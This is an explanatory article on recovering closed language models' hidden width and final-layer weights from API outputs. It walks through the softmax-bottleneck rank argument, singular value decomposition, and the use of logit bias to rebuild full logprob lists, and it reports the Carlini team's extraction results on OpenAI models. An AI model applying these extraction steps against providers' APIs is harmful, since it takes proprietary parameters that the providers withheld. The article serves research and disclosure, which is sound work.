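# Inferring the hidden architecture of language models from their API outputs

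## What does an API show of a language model, and what does it hide?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The companies behind the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface). A customer sends text to an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves one named model, and gets an answer back. This is called black-box access because the customer chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. Staff at the company have direct access, or white-box access. They can read the weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the activations, which are the values the model computes on its way to an answer.

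API outputs reveal more about a language model than one might expect. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent under $20 on ordinary API queries and recovered the exact widths of two small OpenAI models, 1,024 and 2,048, which no outsider had confirmed before. Width is one basic measure of a model's size, and it is easiest to explain by following a single query through the model.

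### From a prompt to the next token

Suppose a customer sends the words "The capital of France is". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while that of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta whose weights are public, has 32,000.

The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is called the hidden dimension, or width. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers with the same basic structure. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and then a small neural network processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector without changing its number of entries, so it still has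 d entries after the last layer. The number of layers is the model's depth.

The final layer's output at the last token, after a final rescaling, is the hidden state h, a list of d numbers. These numbers hold everything the model has extracted from the prompt and will use to choose the next token. A typical large model has a few thousand of them. The LLaMA models, for example, have widths d of 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192.

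Most of the mathematics of API inference concerns the model's final layer, a matrix W called the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary and d columns. To score a token, the model multiplies the token's row by h, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is the token's logit, a raw score that can be any real number. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses a running example with a vocabulary of v = 100,000 and a width of d = 4,096. In that example, W has about 410 million entries and turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a list of 100,000.

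Logits are not yet probabilities, since they can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function repairs this. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad \ell = Wh$$

The software draws one token at random according to p, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

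APIs that report these probabilities usually give their logarithms, or logprobs. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives log p_i = ℓ_i − log Σ_j e^{ℓ_j}, and the last term is the same for every token. A full list of logprobs is therefore the list of logits with the same unknown constant subtracted from each, and the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between their logits.

Some APIs also let the customer reach into this last step, in two ways. Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. A low T gives the leading token nearly all the probability, and a high T evens things out. Logit bias adds a number of the customer's choosing to the logits of particular tokens, so that the model samples from softmax(Wh + b). In OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main endpoints, temperature runs from 0 to 2 and a bias from −100 to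 100, where the extremes in effect ban a token or force it. A made-up vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show both at work:

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability with +3 on "located" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 66.5% | −0.41 | 86.7% | 24.5% |
| a | 1 | 24.5% | −1.41 | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| located | 0 | 9.0% | −2.41 | 1.6% | 66.5% |

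The last column shows why logit bias matters so much to anyone studying a model from outside. If an API returns only the top token and its logprob, the customer normally sees "Paris" and gets no figure for "located". Adding 3 to the logit of "located" makes it the top token, so the API returns its logprob. Because the customer knows the size of the bias, they can calculate the original probability of 9%.

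### What comes back to the customer

Providers differ in how much of all this they pass on. From most to least, an answer may contain:

1. All the logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model with such an API and used the case only to develop their method. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home has them.
2. The logprobs of the top few tokens. OpenAI's reference page allows up to 20 at each position.
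3. The logprob of the token that the software actually picked. OpenAI gives a placeholder value of −9999 when that token falls outside the top 20.
4. A ranking of the likeliest tokens, without numbers.
5. The text alone.

Sampled text reveals much less than logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logits at one position are 100,000 real numbers, while a sampled token carries at most 17 bits. Sampling is also random, so a customer needs about 800 repeats of the same query to learn that "located" has a probability of 9%, give or take a percentage point. With logprobs, one query is enough. The largest current models tend to reveal the least. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove both temperature and logprobs from requests to GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026.

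With a model like Astra, even the text is less direct evidence than it used to be, because the model can produce a long chain of thought before it answers. The customer pays for these reasoning tokens and gets a count of them, but only the provider can see them in full. The visible answer depends on them as well as on the prompt.

A customer can time every response, whatever else the provider removes from the output. Response time depends partly on how much arithmetic each token needs, so it holds some information about the model, though server load and hardware obscure it. Security researchers would call this a side channel, meaning information that leaks through how a system runs rather than through its official output. Carlini and colleagues exclude timing by assumption, which simplifies their mathematics, but a real customer can still measure it. OpenAI guards against a related leak by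 padding streamed answers with random characters, so that the sizes of the data packets reveal less. The padding is on by default, and OpenAI tells developers they can switch it off if they trust the network. It protects customers from eavesdroppers but doesn't prevent a customer from timing the responses.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers hold back the full list of probabilities partly because 100,000 numbers per token are expensive to send. They add that full outputs are also useful to people the provider may not want to help, such as those reconstructing a hidden prompt or training a rival model.

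### What providers keep to themselves

Providers of closed models usually do not publish the width, the depth or the parameter count, which is the total number of weights. They also usually do not disclose whether the model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the parameters. Customers have no direct way to see whether a provider has quantized the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Quantization makes a model cheaper to run and changes its outputs slightly. An API also usually hides the training data, the version of the model running today, and the system prompt, a set of instructions that a company or app developer places ahead of the customer's own text.

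OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known refusal to share such details. As Carlini and colleagues quote it, OpenAI left out the architecture "(including model size)", the hardware, the training compute, the dataset construction and the training method, citing the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". Google withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model in the same year.

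The commercial reason is easy to believe, given what these models cost to train. The safety reason, that attackers do better when they know more about their target, is true in general but seems weak for a fact like the width. Carlini and colleagues had an incentive to play up their result, yet they write only that recovering a final layer makes a model slightly less of a black box and might help with future attacks.

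Practice has not changed much since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a long document about the model's safety, with a short section on data and training. In it, OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and taught it to reason through reinforcement learning, but gives no width, depth or parameter count. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists what customers need for planning and billing: a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. The closest thing to a figure about how the model was made is in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act. The form has three boxes for the amount of training text, and OpenAI ticked the largest, "more than 10 trillion tokens", which has no upper limit.

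Anthropic also did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 when it launched them in June 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!* by DeepLearning.AI, an education company that reports AI news.

The same launch shows why it is worth asking which model is running. Anthropic explains in its system card that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, and that Fable adds safeguards for general release. When those safeguards flag a request in Anthropic's apps, a different model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app notifies the user. The API blocks flagged requests by default. So two names can refer to the same weights, and a request to one model can be answered by a model with different weights. The model behind a name can also change over time. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison scores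 for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose these facts, but a customer who had only the outputs would have to infer them.

### Copying a model and learning what is inside it

Talk of "stealing" a model often refers to distillation, which means collecting a large number of a model's answers and training a second model to imitate them. Providers take this seriously, and Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers that look for distillation attempts. But a good imitation reveals very little about the original's internal structure. A student model of width 2,000 can learn to imitate a teacher of width 8,000 without its owner finding out the teacher's width. Likewise, knowing that a model has a width of 4,096 doesn't enable anyone to reproduce its answers.

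Researchers on model stealing make a related distinction between accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy performs as well as the original on some set of tasks, which is usually all a distiller wants, while a faithful copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Carlini and colleagues class their attack under fidelity because it recovers actual weights. But even perfect fidelity only describes behaviour, and two models could in principle agree on every input and still be built differently. A claim about a model's internals therefore needs a separate argument for why the outputs imply it.

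Such an argument must establish that the hidden fact is identifiable, meaning that no two different values of it could have produced the same outputs. The question is then which hidden facts about a language model are identifiable from its outputs.

Because of the softmax, even full outputs leave one small fact open, the absolute size of the logits. Adding 7 to every logit in the table above turns 2, 1, 0 into 9, 8, 7. Every term in the formula's numerator and denominator grows by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. A customer who had every probability for every prompt still couldn't tell which set of logits the model had computed. The 800 repeats needed to estimate one probability from text are a different sort of obstacle, which enough money and time can overcome. Full outputs can, however, reveal the width d. Because d is much smaller than v, the logits can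 never fill the 100,000-dimensional space they are written in, a restriction known as the softmax bottleneck, and comparing the logits from enough outputs reveals it.

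## How do outputs reveal a model's width and final layer?

A made-up model with four tokens and a width of 2 is small enough to check by hand, and the same reasoning works for a model with 100,000 tokens. Call the tokens A, B, C and D, and suppose that three prompts lead to the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). Multiplying each token's row of W by each hidden state gives these logits:

| Token | Row of W | Logit for h = (1, 2) | Logit for h = (3, 1) | Logit for h = (2, −1) |
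|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Each prompt gives four logits, but the third prompt's logits can be computed from the first two prompts' logits. The third column equals the second minus the first (2 = 3 − 1, −1 = 1 − 2, and so on), because the hidden state (2, −1) is (3, 1) minus (1, 2) and multiplying by W preserves sums and differences. A fourth prompt's logits could also be computed from the first two columns. A hidden state here has only two entries, so scaling and adding (1, 2) and (3, 1) can produce every possible hidden state, and scaling and adding their logits in the same way gives the new prompt's logits.

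Suppose an outsider sees only the logits, not W or the hidden states. They can still notice that every other column is a linear combination of the same two columns, and so work out that the width is 2.

The number of independent columns in a matrix is its rank. For a real model, put the logits from n prompts side by side in a matrix Q with v rows and n columns. Every column is W times some hidden state, so

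$$Q = [\,\ell_1 \;\cdots\; \ell_n\,] = W\,[\,h_1 \;\cdots\; h_n\,] = WH, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(Q) \le d$$

The inequality holds because W has only d columns, and a product of two matrices can't have a higher rank than either of them. With a width of 4,096, at most 4,096 prompts can add a new direction, however many are sent.

According to Carlini and colleagues, the rank equals d if the hidden states point in d independent directions, which takes at least d reasonably varied prompts, and the columns of W are independent of one another. They consider a failure of either condition very unlikely. The vocabulary must also be larger than the width. If a model worked on single bytes, with about 256 possible tokens, and had a width of 4,096, the rank of its logits would never exceed 256. When a condition fails, the rank is too low, so in exact arithmetic it is always a lower bound on the width.

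### The softmax bottleneck and the model image

Yang and colleagues formalized this restriction as the softmax bottleneck in 2017, and it applies to essentially all modern language models, according to *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025). Much of the earlier research treated it as a limit on what a model can express, since a model with a narrow final layer can't produce every possible pattern of probabilities. Researchers later used it to study closed models.

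Finlayson and colleagues call the set of outputs a model can reach its image. In the example, the image is a flat plane in four-dimensional space, where the logit of C always equals A's plus B's and the logit of D always equals A's minus B's. No hidden state could produce the logits (1, 2, 3, 0), because D's logit would have to be 1 − 2 = −1.

Adding the two equations shows that A's logit is always halfway between those of C and D, so A can never be the model's top choice. Finlayson and colleagues point out that real models can also have such tokens, and that an outsider who knows the image can find them without seeing W.

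Knowing the image also reduces the number of measurements needed for later outputs. Once an outsider knows the two equations, they can calculate the logits of C and D from those of A and B. Likewise, for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, about 4,000 logits determine the other 96,000. For an API that shows five logprobs at a time, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this cuts the number of queries per complete output from 20,000 to about 800.

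Golowich and colleagues looked for a similar structure over longer stretches of text. They built matrices from open models' logits in which each row stands for the beginning of a text and the columns cover many possible continuations. These matrices are also close to low rank, but they show that the softmax bottleneck doesn't explain this. The pattern develops during training, while the softmax bottleneck is there from initialization because W always has d columns. The approximation also improves gradually as the rank increases, with no sudden drop in error at the width, so next-token logits are better evidence for finding d.

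### Working with logprobs and rounding errors

The constant that separates logprobs from logits differs from prompt to prompt, and this spoils the neat subtraction. In the example, the logprobs are:

- (−2.42, −1.42, −0.42, −4.42) for h = (1, 2)
- (−1.44, −3.44, −0.44, −2.44) for h = (3, 1)
- (−1.42, −4.42, −2.42, −0.42) for h = (2, −1)

Subtracting the first list from the second gives (0.98, −2.02, −0.02, 1.98), which misses the third list by 2.40 in every entry.

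The cure is to centre each list by subtracting its own average. The logits (1, 2, 3, −1) have an average of 1.25, so they become (−0.25, 0.75, 1.75, −2.25). The logprobs for the same prompt have an average of −2.17, and they become the same four numbers. The constant has disappeared, and the third centred list is again the second minus the first. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, write this with a matrix C that subtracts the average:

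$$C \log \mathrm{softmax}(Wh) = CWh, \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{v}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

Here **1** is a column of v ones. Centring lowers the rank by at most one, and only if some combination of W's columns has the same value for every token. A full set of logprobs is therefore as good as a full set of logits for measuring the width.

Rounding is more of a nuisance because computers store these numbers with limited precision, so a real third column is never exactly the second minus the first. If we treated the stored numbers as exact, every prompt would look independent of the earlier ones, and the rank would keep rising with each new prompt.

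A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, solves this. It finds perpendicular directions in the data and measures how strongly the columns extend along each one. These measurements are the singular values, and the rank is the number of them above zero. In the example, they are 6.7, 3.9 and 0. If rounding changed the last column to (2.01, −1, 0.99, 3), they would be 6.7, 3.9 and about 0.007. The last value is no longer zero, but it is more than 500 times smaller than the second, so it is easy to recognise as a rounding error.

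Carlini and colleagues therefore look for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. They illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, they find no drop, because each prompt still adds a direction. Beyond 2,048 prompts, the number of large singular values stops growing.

They also save effort by using only part of the vocabulary. Almost any set of more than d tokens works. In the example, the rows for A, B and C are enough to show that the rank is 2.

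### Tests on models of known width

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open-weight models, where anyone can look up the right answer:

| Model | True width | Width found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

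Five of the six estimates are within one of the true width, and the exception is GPT-2 Small. The researchers ran 10,000 queries through that model and applied the same decomposition directly to its hidden states. At the model's default precision, the hidden states varied in only 757 directions. When the researchers repeated the calculation at much higher precision, all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen were far weaker than the rest. So the method had correctly measured the number of directions the running model uses, which is slightly lower than the width in its specification.

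For a closed model, the rank gives an effective width, which normally equals the nominal width but can be smaller. It can also be larger than the true width if a provider deliberately pads the final layer to make the model look wider.

Lower precision doesn't seem to make a model's width much harder to recover. Carlini and colleagues quantized LLaMA 7B from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and found the same width each time from the same number of queries.

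With a small change, the method also shows which kind of normalization a model uses before its final layer. Most models use either RMSNorm, which only rescales the hidden state, or LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries. That subtraction makes the entries add up to zero, which lowers the rank by one. Models with LayerNorm usually add a learned constant vector afterwards, which brings the rank back up to d. Subtracting the average output from every output cancels this constant, so the measured rank falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm and stays the same if it uses RMSNorm. The test gave the right answer for the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. It also indicated LayerNorm in two closed OpenAI models, ada and babbage, as expected from OpenAI's older designs.

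### From a few logprobs to a full list

The method described so far requires logprobs for every token, or at least for more than d of them. The commercial APIs of early 2024 returned logprobs for only the top few tokens, but logit bias made the method work on them.

In the "Paris" example, suppose the API returns the top two logprobs and a customer adds 3 to the logit of "located". The API then returns −0.41 for "located" and −1.41 for "Paris". Subtracting the first from the second gives −1, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the raised logit of "located". Adding back the 3 gives the original gap of 2, which matches the original logits of 2 and 0.

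"Paris" serves here as a reference token R, against which the customer compares every other token i. If z stands for an original logit, y for a reported logprob and B for the bias, then

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

Comparing each token with the same reference token gives all the logits up to a shared constant, which centring removes. An API that returns five logprobs reveals four new tokens per query, since the reference takes up one place, so a vocabulary of 100,000 needs 25,000 queries for one complete list. In tests, this approach recovered logits to about 23 bits of precision, which is easily enough to see the drop in the singular values.

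OpenAI's API could give different numbers for the same query. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that this was because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They left a second token unbiased and used the gap between it and the reference token to tell the copies apart. This worked, but it made each complete list several times more expensive.

Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the problem before publishing, and both companies changed their APIs. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that neither group's method works once a provider removes logit bias.

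### What the method found in OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to test five of the models it was selling on January 1, 2024. The costs below are for API queries. Those marked as estimates are for final layers the researchers chose not to extract.

| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
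| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, a check that outsiders who study closed models rarely get. This makes the result much stronger than the open-model tests alone, because it shows that the method worked through a commercial API, with its rounding and limits, on models whose design the researchers didn't know.

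The researchers published the first three widths because OpenAI had since deprecated those models. They withheld the two gpt-3.5-turbo figures at OpenAI's request. The published widths show that babbage-002 is narrower than babbage, so a newer model with the same name isn't necessarily as wide.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They first checked their method on three Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and each time the singular values dropped at the index equal to the model's width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from the 0125 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values of these outputs dropped between indices 4,600 and 4,650.

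Their best guess for the true width was lower, at 4,096, for two reasons. Designers have traditionally set widths to powers of two, and 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12. Errors in the data would also raise the estimate, because a corrupted output usually falls outside the model's image and adds an extra direction. If 504 of the outputs were corrupted, a model with a width of 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600.

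The point about errors is sound, so the raw figure is best read as an upper limit. The argument from powers of two is weak, because several models have widths that aren't powers of two. The confirmed width of babbage-002 is 1,536, GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and two of the LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656. Ellis and colleagues round their own estimates to multiples of 128, because the widths of deployed models nearly always follow a pattern of this sort. The only multiple of 128 between 4,600 and 4,650 is 4,608. If that were the true width, the measurement would have been almost exactly right, whereas a width of 4,096 would mean that about one output in twelve was corrupted. The API was inconsistent enough to make that possible, but 4,608 looks at least as likely.

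Nobody has publicly confirmed either number. Finlayson and colleagues' 2025 paper still lists 4,650 as an estimated upper limit. The figures OpenAI confirmed privately to Carlini's team may not settle the matter, since they concern other versions of the model.

### Recovering the final layer itself

The outputs that reveal d also contain most of W. The singular value decomposition splits Q into three matrices, Q = UΣVᵀ. U and V hold the perpendicular directions, and Σ holds the singular values. After dropping the tiny values that come from rounding, U has one row per token and d columns, which is the same shape as W. Because Q is also WH, multiplying both expressions by V gives

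$$U\Sigma = WHV = WG, \qquad G = HV$$

The outsider can calculate the left side from the logits, but they don't know the d × d matrix G because it depends on the hidden states. So they get the final layer in the wrong coordinates, with every row of W multiplied by G.

In the four-token model, suppose G turns out to be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1):

| Token | True row of W | Recovered row of WG |
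|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| D | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

The recovered rows produce the same logits as the true ones if the hidden states change to match. For example, the hidden state (1, 2) becomes (−1, 2), and multiplying the recovered rows by it still gives 1, 2, 3 and −1. For any invertible matrix G, WG times G⁻¹h equals Wh, so it is impossible to tell from the logits alone which rows and hidden states are the model's own.

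This distortion preserves some facts about the tokens. A's row is still halfway between C's and D's, so the outsider can tell that A will never come first. But the distortion changes lengths and angles. The true rows for C and D are at right angles, while the recovered ones are about 63 degrees apart, so the recovered angles would mislead anyone using them to judge which tokens the model treats as similar.

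Carlini and colleagues tested their recovered layers by finding the G that best fit them to the true layers, then measuring the remaining difference. On the six open models, the typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006. Random weights give an error of about 0.02, at least 30 times larger. The errors for ada and babbage were 0.0005 and 0.0007, but an outsider couldn't have measured these without OpenAI's cooperation, because the comparison requires the real weights.

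G contains d² unknown numbers. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, that is about 17 million unknowns, compared with 525 million entries in W. The outputs therefore determine roughly 97% of the final layer's degrees of freedom, and the remaining 3% correspond to the choice of coordinates.

Logprobs also leave out one piece of the final layer. Chen and Gong (2026) explain in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that adding the same row of numbers to every token's row of W changes no probabilities. In the four-token model, adding (1, 1) to each row raises all four logits by 3 for the hidden state (1, 2) and by 4 for (3, 1), and the softmax cancels these equal shifts. Logprobs therefore determine only CWG, the centred version of the recovered layer. The missing row has just d numbers and doesn't affect the text the model generates.

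Even that row can sometimes be recovered, because the argument assumes exact arithmetic. Chen and Gong found that when software adds a customer's bias to a logit, the rounding depends slightly on the logit's absolute size. On their own server, they used this effect to recover WG, including the shared row, for a very small open model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64. They needed only the tokens the model output under different biases, without any logprobs.

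### How normalization narrows the answer

There is a way to learn more about G, and it uses the normalization step just before the final layer. RMSNorm divides a vector x by the typical size of its entries:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

The small number ε only prevents division by zero. If we ignore it, the normalized vector has length √d for every prompt, so it always lies on a sphere of that radius. For a width of 4,096, the radius is 64.

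Models then usually multiply each entry by a learned scale γ, and some also add a learned shift β, before W turns the result into logits. Written out, with ⊙ for multiplying entry by entry,

$$\ell = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\hat{x} + W\beta$$

The scale γ multiplies the columns of W, so one can treat the two as a single matrix. That matrix stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and Wβ moves the ellipsoid's centre. The model's logits therefore lie on the surface of an ellipsoid inside the model image. Centring is also linear, so the centred logprobs lie on an ellipsoid too. The same argument holds for LayerNorm, except that the sphere and the ellipsoid have one fewer dimension.

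To see why this helps, suppose that the four-token model normalizes its hidden states, so that they all lie on a circle of radius √2. (The hidden states used earlier had different lengths, which normalization would have prevented.) An outsider working in the coordinates of WG doesn't see the circle. For a hidden state (h₁, h₂) they have g = G⁻¹h = (h₁ − h₂, h₂), and these points lie on the ellipse

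$$(g_1 + g_2)^2 + g_2^2 = 2$$

The outsider knows that the original shape was a circle, so they can look for a change of coordinates that makes the ellipse round again. Replacing (g₁, g₂) with (g₁ + g₂, g₂) makes it round, and in this case also restores the true hidden states. But the outsider can't know that the hidden states are the true ones, because the circle would still be a circle if they rotated it by 30 degrees, and the rotated coordinates would fit the outputs just as well.

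The ellipsoid lets the outsider remove the stretching in G, leaving a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror reflection. For a width of 4,096, this reduces the number of unknowns from about 17 million to about 8 million. Because rotations preserve lengths and angles, the outsider could now measure which tokens' rows are close together, at least with the scale γ included. Carlini and colleagues prove that the outsider could not recover the rotation itself, because rotating a transformer's hidden states throughout and adjusting the weights to compensate would produce identical outputs.

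They mention a possible exception when a provider stores W with only 4 or 8 bits per weight. The true entries then all fall on a coarse grid, and in principle only one choice of coordinates would put every entry on it. Finding that choice is a very hard computational problem in general, and they leave open whether it is hard for real models.

In practice, only WG can be recovered efficiently. This takes slightly more than d complete outputs and a routine calculation. Finding the ellipsoid takes about d²/2 outputs, or 8.4 million for a width of 4,096, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of d, so current methods are too slow for large models. Carlini and colleagues found the ellipsoid for Pythia-14M, one of the smallest Pythia models. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues found it for a model with about a million parameters and a width of 64. Their estimates were close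 to the true values but slightly too small, because ε leaves the hidden states just inside the sphere.

Carlini's team recovered the final layer of Pythia-14M up to an orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection, but recovered those of ada and babbage only up to an unknown G. This difference is easy to lose in summaries. Ellis and colleagues, for example, write that the team recovered the final layer up to an orthogonal transformation, without distinguishing between the models.

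### How much of the model this is

Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its final layer has about 525 million weights (128,256 × 4,096), or about 6.5% of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters.

The final layer's share of the weights is usually smaller in larger models. LLaMA 65B's final layer has 32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The final layer grows in proportion to the width, while the main weight matrices inside each transformer layer grow with the square of the width, and wider models tend to have more of those layers. A bigger vocabulary raises the share, but it stays small in very large models.

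The method recovers the width used throughout the model, but only the final layer's weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the preceding layer, because transformer layers aren't linear and the rank argument no longer applies.

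## What do outputs leave undetermined about the layers inside?

Some of a model's weights are hard to calculate from its outputs, but others aren't identifiable, so no method can recover them.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a strict test of identifiability. Write θ for all of a model's weights and p for the probabilities they produce. The weights are identifiable if

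$$p_{\theta} = p_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \theta'$$

A neural network's outputs almost never determine its weights uniquely, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes. Hardly anyone would count the result as a different model. Researchers therefore ask whether a network is identifiable up to some list of harmless changes, meaning whether its outputs determine everything about the weights except those changes. The interesting cases are models that give the same outputs but work differently inside.

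### Rotating a whole transformer

The rotation that remains after recovering the final layer is a harmless change. To see it at work, take the four-token model again and turn its hidden state and every row of W by 90 degrees:

| Token | Row of W | Rotated row | Logit for h = (1, 2) | Logit for rotated h = (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
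| C | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| D | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |

The same thing happens for any orthogonal matrix O. Such a matrix satisfies OᵀO = I, so

$$(WO^{\top})(Oh) = W(O^{\top}O)h = Wh$$

Carlini and colleagues prove that a whole transformer allows such a rotation by following the vector through the model. Each step reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. They multiply all the weights that write to the vector by O, and all the weights that read from it by Oᵀ on the input side. This rotates the vector everywhere, but each step undoes the rotation as it reads, so it computes the same thing as before.

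Normalization complicates the argument because it comes between the vector and the weights that multiply it. A rotation O doesn't change a vector's length, so dividing by the length before or after rotating gives the same result, even with the small ε in the formula. But applying the learned scale γ before or after rotating can give different results, because γ multiplies each entry separately. The proof therefore replaces each matrix M that multiplies the normalized vector with M diag(γ) Oᵀ diag(γ)⁻¹, which cancels the scale, undoes the rotation and then restores the scale. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, so in that case O must map (1, 1, ..., 1) to itself or its negative.

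In the rotated model, every attention step still draws on the same earlier tokens, and every neuron in the small networks still responds to the same texts. Only the coordinates of the vectors passed between layers have changed. No one can therefore determine the 17th entry of the hidden state from the outputs, but this argument alone doesn't rule out inferring which steps the model carries out.

### Weights that no prompt exercises

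Other changes go deeper. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, studied the block just beneath the final layer in a toy model. Khilar is an independent researcher, and the note is candid that its main results rest on classical mathematics. The toy model has a width of 64, but each input contains only 8 numbers' worth of content, which a fixed matrix B spreads across the 64 entries. A block with 32 neurons then processes the vector:

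$$g = \mathrm{norm}\big(x + W_2 \tanh(W_1 x)\big), \qquad x = Bs, \quad s \in \mathbb{R}^8$$

The inner matrix W₁ has 32 rows and 64 columns, so it contains 2,048 parameters. Its inputs always lie in the same 8 dimensions, so what it would do to vectors in the remaining 56 doesn't affect the outputs. W₁ can therefore be changed in 32 × 56 = 1,792 independent ways without changing the outputs, which leaves 87.5% of its degrees of freedom undetermined. These changes don't correspond to 1,792 particular entries. Similarly, if a neuron computes tanh(3x₁ + 5x₂) and x₂ is always zero, replacing the 5 with 500 has no effect. When Khilar altered W₁ in the unused directions, the logits changed by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

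Khilar also added two neurons to the block, increasing its size from 32 neurons to 34. Both had the same incoming weights, but their outgoing weights were c and −c, so their contributions to the vector cancelled and no output changed.

This trick also works in real transformers, because it doesn't depend on the toy example. A whole layer whose outgoing weights are zero would go unnoticed too. So nobody can establish from outputs alone exactly how many neurons, layers or parameters a model has. At best they can find the smallest number that would produce those outputs. In practice this may not matter much, because training is unlikely to produce neurons that cancel perfectly, and a provider would have to pay to run them.

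The 87.5% figure generalizes much less well because it depends on the toy's inputs using only 8 of 64 dimensions. When inputs use k of d dimensions, the free share is (d − k)/d. GPT-2 Small's final hidden states use 757 of 768 directions. If the vectors entering an inner layer were just as varied, only about 1.4% of that layer's reading weights would be free. That percentage is a guess, since the 757 directions were measured at the end of the model.

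Khilar argues that the attack stops at the final layer for lack of information rather than lack of technique. In the toy model, that is true of the 1,792 free parameters. It doesn't follow for the other 256, because they affect the outputs and the experiment gives no reason to think they can't be recovered. Khilar leaves open whether anyone can prove an impossibility result for realistic models.

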